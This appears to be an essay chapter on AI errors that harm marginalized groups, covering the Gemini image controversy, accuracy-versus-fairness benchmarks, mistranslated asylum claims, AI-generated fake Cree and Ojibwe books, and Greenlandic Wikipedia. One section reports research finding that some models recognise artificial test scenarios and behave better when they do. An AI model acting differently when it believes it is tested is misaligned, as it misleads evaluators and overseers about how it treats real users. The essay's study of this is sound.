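Trying to avoid offence can also produce factual mistakes. In February 2024, users discovered that Google's Gemini image generator was drawing Black Vikings and Asian Nazis without being asked to. *FACT-OR-FAIR* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Google suspended the service after wide press coverage. Google explained at the time that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but had failed to allow for cases that clearly shouldn't show a range.

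A racially varied group makes sense if someone asks for a picture of doctors, but not if they ask for German soldiers in 1943. Google had evidently put more work into preventing pictures in which everyone is white than into checking for the opposite fault. Users noticed because most people know roughly what Vikings and Nazis looked like, but they wouldn't know this about the people in a little-known event in Hawaiian history.

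Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. For example, US military draft rules apply to men but not women, so an answer that treats the two alike is wrong. Wang and colleagues' tests of ten models suggested that some methods of reducing bias may weaken this ability.

To measure the conflict between accuracy and fairness, Huang and colleagues asked six language models which group had the highest or lowest value for 19 US statistics, such as poverty and life expectancy. The models were right 84% to 97% of the time about men and women, but 40% to 55% about racial groups. Some of this gap comes from the number of options, since guessing would be right half the time for gender and a quarter of the time for race. Adjusting for this, GPT-4o still did better on gender, where it covered about 91%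 of the distance between guessing and a perfect score, compared with about 39% on race.

The study doesn't show that overcaution about giving offence caused the models' errors. The errors could also arise because ranking four groups is harder than comparing two, or because agencies define racial groups in different ways. Overcautious models would avoid naming Black or Hispanic people for unfavourable statistics and do better on favourable ones, but the overall scores can't show whether this happened.

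Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy limits how evenly a model can spread its answers over the groups. If a model chooses among k groups and is right a share a of the time, then:

maximum evenness = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

An even spread scores 1, and always naming the same group scores 0. With four groups, a model that is always right must score 0, while one that is right 55% of the time can score up to about 0.85. This is only because the question has one correct answer, so spreading answers across the groups makes some of them wrong. The same models spread their answers almost evenly when asked to guess, for instance, which of several strangers had been shoplifting. A model can correctly name the group with the highest poverty rate without assuming that a particular member of it is poor, so the proof doesn't show that reducing prejudice has to make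 models less accurate.

The image results are weaker. Four image generators had to draw a person who represented the highest or lowest value of each statistic, and their choices were close to random. It isn't clear what would make a portrait correct for a statistic such as the unemployment rate. The software that identified race in the pictures was also wrong about a fifth of the time.

### Watched for offence, not for accuracy

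These results suggest a more specific claim about raters, that companies may check answers about marginalized groups much more carefully for offence than for accuracy. Errors that an outsider can recognize would then be less common than errors that only someone who knows the subject can recognize.

The dialect results fit this pattern, and so do ChatGPT's kind but sometimes baseless assumptions about gay users. In *WHBench*, too, models avoided biased language far more reliably than they mentioned relevant social conditions. The voting study is partly similar, though the well-known fault there was repeating misleading claims rather than giving offence.

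Google's openly racist search summaries of August 2026 fit less well with the idea that these topics are closely watched for offence. Either they aren't watched that closely, or the checks don't cover enough wordings. The published fact-checks also provide a simpler explanation for the voting study's results.

None of these studies measured how much raters checked, which would require a company's own records of what its raters looked for on each topic. Without those records, outsiders could compare a model's answers to questions about the same groups before and after feedback training. If raters watch mainly for offence, offensive answers should fall sharply while factual errors and omissions hardly change. If attention to offence causes errors, accuracy on questions about race should fall during training, or at least improve less than on equally difficult questions about a neutral topic,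 such as the populations of four states.

### Whether models behave better in tests

A model's answers may also depend on whether the request looks like a test. Researchers have found that recent models can often distinguish an artificial scenario from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they recognize a scenario as artificial. Most of this work concerns deception, sabotage and other misconduct. No published study seems to have measured the effect on tests of bias or of knowledge about particular groups.

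Bias tests are probably easy for models to recognize. Few real users write "I identify as straight" before a question about loneliness, and many tests have been on the web for years. If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, the results will understate how much prejudice ordinary users encounter. Dialect tests are less prone to this problem because they don't mention race, though asking a model to judge a stranger from one sentence is still unusual.

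Whether a model recognizes a test should matter less for errors that come from missing knowledge. A model that never learned the difference between two Māui stories can't identify the right one just because it is being tested. It could still express uncertainty more often during the test, which would lower its error rate there but not for ordinary users.

Tests can also differ from real use even when the model doesn't recognize that it is being tested. ISD reached five of its six models through developer APIs, which may lack the instructions and safeguards in the companies' own apps. Those models may therefore have given ISD better or worse answers than a voter would have seen.

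To measure how a model's answers change when it recognizes a test, researchers could write each question in two ways, once as an obvious test item and once as part of an everyday request, such as help with a school newsletter. They would use matched questions about a majority and a minority, and the same version of the model throughout. If the gap between the groups were wider in the everyday requests, ordinary benchmarks would be underestimating it.

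## Reported cases where nobody present could check the output

Benchmarks and audits identify wrong answers but don't trace their effects. Journalists, translators and language teachers have documented a few cases in which people accepted an error and harm resulted. In most of these cases, the people who relied on the text didn't know one of the languages involved.

### One pronoun in an asylum claim

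A Pashto speaker who had fled Afghanistan told US officials in interviews that she went through a particular event alone. Her written application seemed to say that other people had been with her, and a US court denied her asylum claim because the two accounts didn't match. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), the translator Uma Mirkhail reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated translation tool had changed "I" to "we".

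The judge had noticed that something was wrong but blamed the woman instead of the translation. "We" is an ordinary word that doesn't suggest a machine's mistake. If the tool had produced nonsense, the judge might have asked for a new translation. Only someone who could read Pashto and had access to her file could have found this error.

The same error would probably have done less harm in Spanish, because many people who work in US courts read some Spanish. But knowing the language isn't always enough. Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes another case from Mirkhail's network of translators who help migrants. A woman seeking asylum from domestic violence said that "mi jefe" had abused her. An AI tool translated this literally as "my boss", but she was using a colloquial term for her father. She lost her claim at first and won it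 after the network's translators intervened.

Data scarcity can't easily explain the second error, since Spanish is one of the best-documented languages. The tool gave the most common meaning of the phrase, and a Spanish speaker who didn't know the colloquialism might have done the same.

### An applicant who couldn't read the form

"Carlos" (a pseudonym), a Brazilian who fled gang activity and spent six months in US immigration detention, can't read and speaks only Portuguese. He filled in his asylum papers by talking to a tablet with a translation app, and neither side could check the translation. The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), a Thomson Reuters Foundation report, says the form sent to the court had the wrong names for his city and state, and that some sentences were reversed.

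Samara Zuza, a translator who later worked with Carlos, thinks these mistakes led officials to reject the first attempts to get him released. He got out in May 2020, after the two had started working together. Zuza's opinion is the only evidence connecting the errors to the rejections, and some of the errors may have come from the app transcribing his speech incorrectly. Portuguese also has plenty of training text. A clerk with a map of Brazil could have questioned the place names without knowing any Portuguese, but apparently nobody did.

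Hospitals can have the same problem if they use machine translation for discharge instructions or show patients a computer-generated signer. Hearing staff who don't know sign language can judge only whether the hands move smoothly. A deaf patient would notice nonsense, but might not notice that a fluent instruction gives twice the right dose.

Nobody outside the US government knows how often immigration cases depend on machine translation. Rest of World found that several large translation companies with federal immigration contracts advertise it, but each agency decides whether to use it. The reporter, Andrew Deck, told PBS that supporters present the technology as a way to process applications faster, with 1.6 million then waiting, but that it is also a way to cut costs. Google told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that it tests Google Translate in every language it supports, 133 at the time.

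These reports are from 2023 and describe earlier cases. Translation tools have improved since then. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* that Google Translate alone now handles about a trillion words a month. Experts also warn that errors become harder to find as the text sounds more natural. If so, forms as garbled as Carlos's should become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining errors should resemble the change from "I" to "we".

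### Books of invented Cree

Laurie McLeod-Shabogesic coordinates work on Anishinaabemowin, the Ojibwe language, for the Anishinabek Nation in Ontario. She collects books about the language and ordered one on common Ojibwe verbs from Amazon. She told Becking, in *Fraudulent Anishinaabemowin resources a serious concern*, that it looked like a great resource at first glance but was "riddled with inaccurate translations". The supposed author, Noah Whitecloud, appeared to be invented. Similar books covered Plains Cree, Blackfoot, Inuktitut and other languages.

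Reporters at APTN News, a Canadian Indigenous broadcaster, checked a book of Cree adjectives credited to "Thomas Bear" (*Amazon removes questionable Plains Cree language book*). They showed a sample to Kevin Lewis, a Plains Cree instructor, who saw within seconds that something was wrong. Most of the words were mistranslated or made up, and Lewis said that Cree doesn't really have adjectives.

The linguist Antti Arppe went through sample pages word by word and judged five of the first eight verbs and three of the first seven nouns entirely wrong (*AI – Artificial Idiocy, not Intelligence*, working report, University of Alberta, 2024).

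| Cree word | Meaning given in the book | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| amisk | time | beaver |
| êkwa | thing | and |
| itêw | be | he or she speaks to someone |
| mîcisow | get | he or she has a meal |
| nâpêw | man | man |

Most of these are real Cree words, so a beginner who looked one up online to see whether it existed would be reassured.

People who knew no Cree could still find signs that the book was unreliable. APTN's reporters searched for its ISBN, the number that identifies a published book, and found nothing. Three AI detectors rated the introduction as 100% AI-generated, though such programs are unreliable. One sample sentence was gibberish even in English, repeating "if you embrace it" three times. These checks gave good reasons not to buy the book, but they couldn't show what Cree words mean, such as that *amisk* means "beaver".

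Arppe also asked ChatGPT for common Cree words and got similar gibberish, though this doesn't prove that ChatGPT wrote the books. Even someone who knows no Cree could see that the answers were inconsistent. *Nīhithaw* meant "to sleep" in a list of verbs but "happy" in a list of adjectives, and *mīcisow* meant "to eat" in the first list but "good" in the second. Some hallucination detectors also catch guesses by asking more than once, but someone who buys a printed book gets only one answer.

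Amazon removed the Cree book and several others after APTN contacted the company. The Ojibwe series had already disappeared after complaints on social media, but it came back under new listings. Smithsonian Magazine also cites a December 2024 report in the Montreal Gazette about similar books for learning Abenaki.

If a French phrasebook translated *castor* ("beaver") as "time", any French speaker could point out the mistake, and the learner could buy a better book. Ojibwe and Cree learners have fewer books to choose from, and many live in cities, far from fluent speakers. McLeod-Shabogesic fears that learners will have to unlearn what the books taught them, and that false words will damage the language. Canada's residential schools had already left many families with painful memories of speaking their language.

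So far this damage is mostly feared rather than documented. All three reviewers of the Cree book called it a scam, so they weren't fooled. None of these reports identifies a learner who was fooled, but a fooled learner would have had no reason to complain.

### An encyclopedia without editors

Volunteers are supposed to correct each of Wikipedia's hundreds of language editions. Greenlandic is an official language with about 60,000 speakers, most of whom could presumably have spotted nonsense in it. But only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, a member of the committee that oversees language editions explains in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, dated 12 September 2025.

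Most of the articles were short or unintelligible. Some text came from early experimental translation programs, and later text from tools such as Google Translate. The people who posted it had presumably accepted sentences they couldn't read. One active administrator, who had studied Greenlandic academically, had to find and delete the nonsense. The committee decided to close the edition, partly because it could harm the language, and to move any remaining content to a site for trial editions.

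Greenlanders may have lost little, since they use the language every day and few seem to have wanted this encyclopedia. Outsiders were more likely to mistake it for real Greenlandic, including AI developers, who routinely use Wikipedia as training text. A model trained on these articles could repeat an older program's mistakes, and someone could then post its translations as new articles. In English, the same bad pages would be a tiny part of the available text. This loop is a plausible risk, but the committee's decision doesn't document a model that learned errors this way.

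AI-written text can also distort the tests that might reveal the problem. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) tested this on Flores, a translation benchmark built from Wikipedia sentences. When the researchers had a GPT model process the sentences first, translation programs usually scored higher, and their ranking sometimes changed. The researchers altered the text on purpose, so this shows only what could happen to such benchmarks.

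Larger Wikipedia editions have people who can read AI translations and respond to errors. Holwerda (2026), in *"AI" translations are ruining Wikipedia*, quotes a 404 Media report that Wikipedia editors restricted several contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding that the translations added errors.

*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) ran an automated check on 889 articles across Wikipedia's language editions. The check flagged an article if its creator used Wikipedia's translation tool or had a username ending in "bot", or if most of its recent editors had such usernames. It flagged 44 of 106 Swahili articles (41.5%), compared with about 15% in Hindi and 13% in Vietnamese. The rate was 7% or lower in most European editions.

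Unlike the other cases, this check covers a known total of articles, including ones nobody complained about. But it measures how people made the articles, not whether they contain errors. A Swahili speaker may have used the translation tool and then corrected every sentence. The comparison with individual European editions is also weak because the researchers sampled only 15 topics in each, so one flagged article is 7%. Swahili-speaking editors could use the check to decide where to look first, but they would still have to read the articles.

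### Small errors and serious harm

The size of a mistake is a poor guide to the damage it does. In September 2026, Facebook translated a Welsh BBC story as a report that two farmers had completed an "ethnic harvesting challenge". Holderness (2026), in *Trust tech translation?*, reports a reader's correction that the farmers had sheared sheep for 24 hours to raise money for charity. Holderness couldn't read Welsh and asked someone to confirm the correction. The translation got the whole event wrong but probably caused only a moment's confusion, while a woman lost her claim to protection after the asylum tool got one pronoun wrong.

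An error rate would count these as one error each. The total harm depends on both how many errors people accept and how much each one costs:

total harm = uncaught errors × average harm per uncaught error

The average harm from these errors is hard to estimate because a few disasters can outweigh thousands of harmless mistakes. The harms also differ in kind, so there is no obvious way to add a denied asylum claim to a wrong word in a dictionary.

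A court can sometimes restore a lost legal right, as it did for the woman whose father was mistranslated as her boss. But someone has to find the error before the government deports the applicant, and even a successful appeal can't undo months spent in detention.

In the APTN report, David Gerhard, head of computer science at the University of Manitoba, describes a reportedly AI-generated guide to the province's wild mushrooms that left out potentially lethal details and gave wrong advice on identifying some species. Gerhard doesn't mention anyone being poisoned. Foragers aren't a marginalized group, and neither are the pancreatic cancer patients who got bad dietary advice from Google's summaries. Errors that could cause irreversible bodily harm can therefore fall outside the topics where raters' ignorance of marginalized groups matters.

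A false belief about a group usually has no single victim who can appeal. In *I Would Never Trust Anything Western*, Mhasakar, Baker-Ramos and colleagues (2025) describe a teacher in Hawaiʻi who complained that ChatGPT portrayed colonization in a "positive light" and who worried about the effect on "a whole generation". The teacher was neither Hawaiian nor local, but had worked with Hawaiian speakers and learned from elders through colleagues, which shows that an outsider can learn enough to notice such a fault. The harm to pupils is a prediction, and measuring it would require testing their beliefs before and after they use the tool.

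Errors in a group's record of its own language or history can outlast the people who could correct them. If the last fluent speakers die while false words are in circulation, later learners may have no way to tell which words were real. This is very unlikely to happen to a language like French, which has millions of speakers and centuries of books. The risk of permanent damage is the strongest reason to think that the same errors can harm some groups more than others, though none of the reported cases has yet caused it.

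People sometimes fail to check output even when they know the subject. In August 2026, a middle school in Louisville, Kentucky, gave its students bound agendas that listed an extra planet called Marc and included a map labelling Kentucky "Venecky" and Illinois "Vitoiis". Novak (2026), in *Which AI Chatbot Did This School Use*, asks why no human caught this before the school handed them out. Any adult there knew enough to spot the errors, so the school missed them through inattention rather than lack of knowledge.

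After the agendas went home, parents noticed the misspellings, and the local news station made fun of the map. The school was somewhat embarrassed, but the students are unlikely to be misled about the name of the place where they live, which the map spelled "Venecky". A map of Anishinaabe place names with equally bad spelling might hang on a classroom wall for years without anyone noticing.

### Which errors become cases

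Someone has to notice an error, and a journalist has to hear about it, before it becomes a reported case:

reported cases = errors × share noticed × share of those that reach a journalist

Suppose that machine translation makes 1,000 serious errors in asylum papers in each of three languages. These figures are invented.

| | Spanish | Pashto | A language with no translators' group |
|---|---|---|---|
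| Errors | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Noticed | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Share of those that reach a journalist | 1% | 5% | 1% |
| Expected number of reported cases | 2 | 5 | 0.2 |

A newspaper reader would conclude that Pashto had the worst problem and that the third language had none, although all three had the same number of errors. Selection makes the problem look worse where an organized group looks for errors and hides it where no such group exists. Most of the asylum cases here come from Respond Crisis Translation, whose members see many applications that have already gone wrong. The language books became known because a professional language coordinator happened to buy one.

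Whether an error is caught also depends on who can see the text. In April 2023, the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a message in Pashto on Twitter. Rest of World reports that native speakers quickly ridiculed it, some of them claiming that not one sentence was legible, and the embassy deleted it. It isn't clear whether a machine had translated the message. The people handling the woman's asylum application couldn't check the Pashto either, but her application wasn't posted where thousands of Pashto speakers could read it.

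Repeated coverage can also make one case look like several. Three sources repeat earlier reporting without adding a new applicant. The Lowy Institute retells the story of the Afghan woman and the changed pronoun, and the AI Incident Database reprints the original article. The OECD's *AI Translation Errors Jeopardize US Asylum Cases* (2023) classifies the asylum reports as an AI incident and a violation of rights, but its evidence includes another newspaper's copy of the Thomson Reuters Foundation story.

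Numbers from such sources should be read with the same care, and neither of the two figures below is an error rate for asylum translation. The Star quotes the head of Respond Crisis Translation as saying that one of its translators had seen machine translation problems in an estimated 40% of his Afghan cases. That is a recollection about one person's workload, and a "problem" need not change a decision. The second figure, from Rest of World, is a forecast about something that hadn't happened. Muhammed Yaseen of the same group predicts that at least 40% of asylum decisions would be incorrect if people relied on machines.

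An immigration agency could find out how often machine translation makes serious errors by choosing closed files at random and paying qualified translators to compare each translation with the original statement. The sample would have to include approved claims and files that drew no complaint. If the translators checked 300 Pashto files and found no serious error, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Checking Spanish files the same way would show whether Pashto speakers face more errors. The translators could also record which errors had affected a decision.
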